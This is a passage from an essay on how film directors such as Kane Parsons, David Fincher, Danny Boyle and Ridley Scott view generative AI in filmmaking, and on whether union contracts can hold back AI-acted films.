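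*Backrooms* is an especially awkward case for Schrader because its 20-year-old director, Kane Parsons, doesn't like generative AI. Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* reprints his remarks that he gets "no enjoyment from using" it creatively and that it defeats the purpose for him. He acknowledged that AI might speed up effects work, but thought the harm it was already doing made that hard to discuss objectively. The film's success shows that a young director can compete without adopting AI, though one hit doesn't prove that refusing it is good business.

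The pressure to use AI for everything except the acting is much stronger. In autumn 2026 some of the best-known directors were using or defending it. The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026) reports that Fincher described the digital alterations in his new film about Cliff Booth, the stuntman from *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*, and couldn't understand why people's "bowels are in an uproar". Booth is played by Brad Pitt, however, and defending changes to a film with a human star is very different from defending a film without one.

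The Playlist reported on September 6 that Danny Boyle, the director of *Trainspotting*, was defending AI in connection with his film *Ink*, while saying that it "shouldn't replace jobs". Rian Johnson, who makes the *Knives Out* mysteries, rejects generative AI. This may be easier for him than for other directors, because people go to those films largely to see a large cast of famous actors.

Older directors are divided as well. Ridley Scott praised the use of AI to render a rhinoceros in *Gladiator II* and said "you have to embrace it". Martin Scorsese has become an adviser to an AI company that Far Out expects to put storyboard artists out of work. James Cameron wants to learn to use AI for his own films but insists that it must never replace actors. Far Out thinks directors of this age are comfortable with AI because they won't have to live with the consequences, much as Schrader joked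 in May. That may explain their enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong about using AI in film.

None of these directors has announced a film with an entirely artificial cast. If the industry is moving in one direction, it is towards films in which software surrounds and sometimes alters human actors, an approach Schrader has dismissed as a hybrid. That would still eliminate jobs, particularly in effects and among storyboard artists and extras, so he could be right that AI will replace a lot of film work even if he is wrong that it will replace lead actors.

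Boyle's principle is about what filmmakers should do, so it doesn't contradict Schrader's prediction about what they will do. But Boyle can apply it only on his own sets. If a few famous directors boycott AI, every other producer is still free to use it, and a director who refuses may lose the job to one who doesn't. A contract works better because it binds competing studios at the same time, so none gains by being the first to drop its actors. It fails when the competition comes from companies that never signed, as happened during the musicians' union's fight against records, when small labels kept recording without its members.

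The commercial performance of AI-acted films will probably test the actors' contract before Schrader does. If an AI-acted film from outside the union system becomes a hit, the studios will want looser terms when the contract expires in 2030, and the union will have less to threaten them with. If such films keep losing money, the studios will have given up very little by agreeing to the present terms. Schrader himself still needs human actors. If the stars of *Non Compos Mentis* are working under the union's contract, its producer can't replace any of them with an AI actor without first giving notice.
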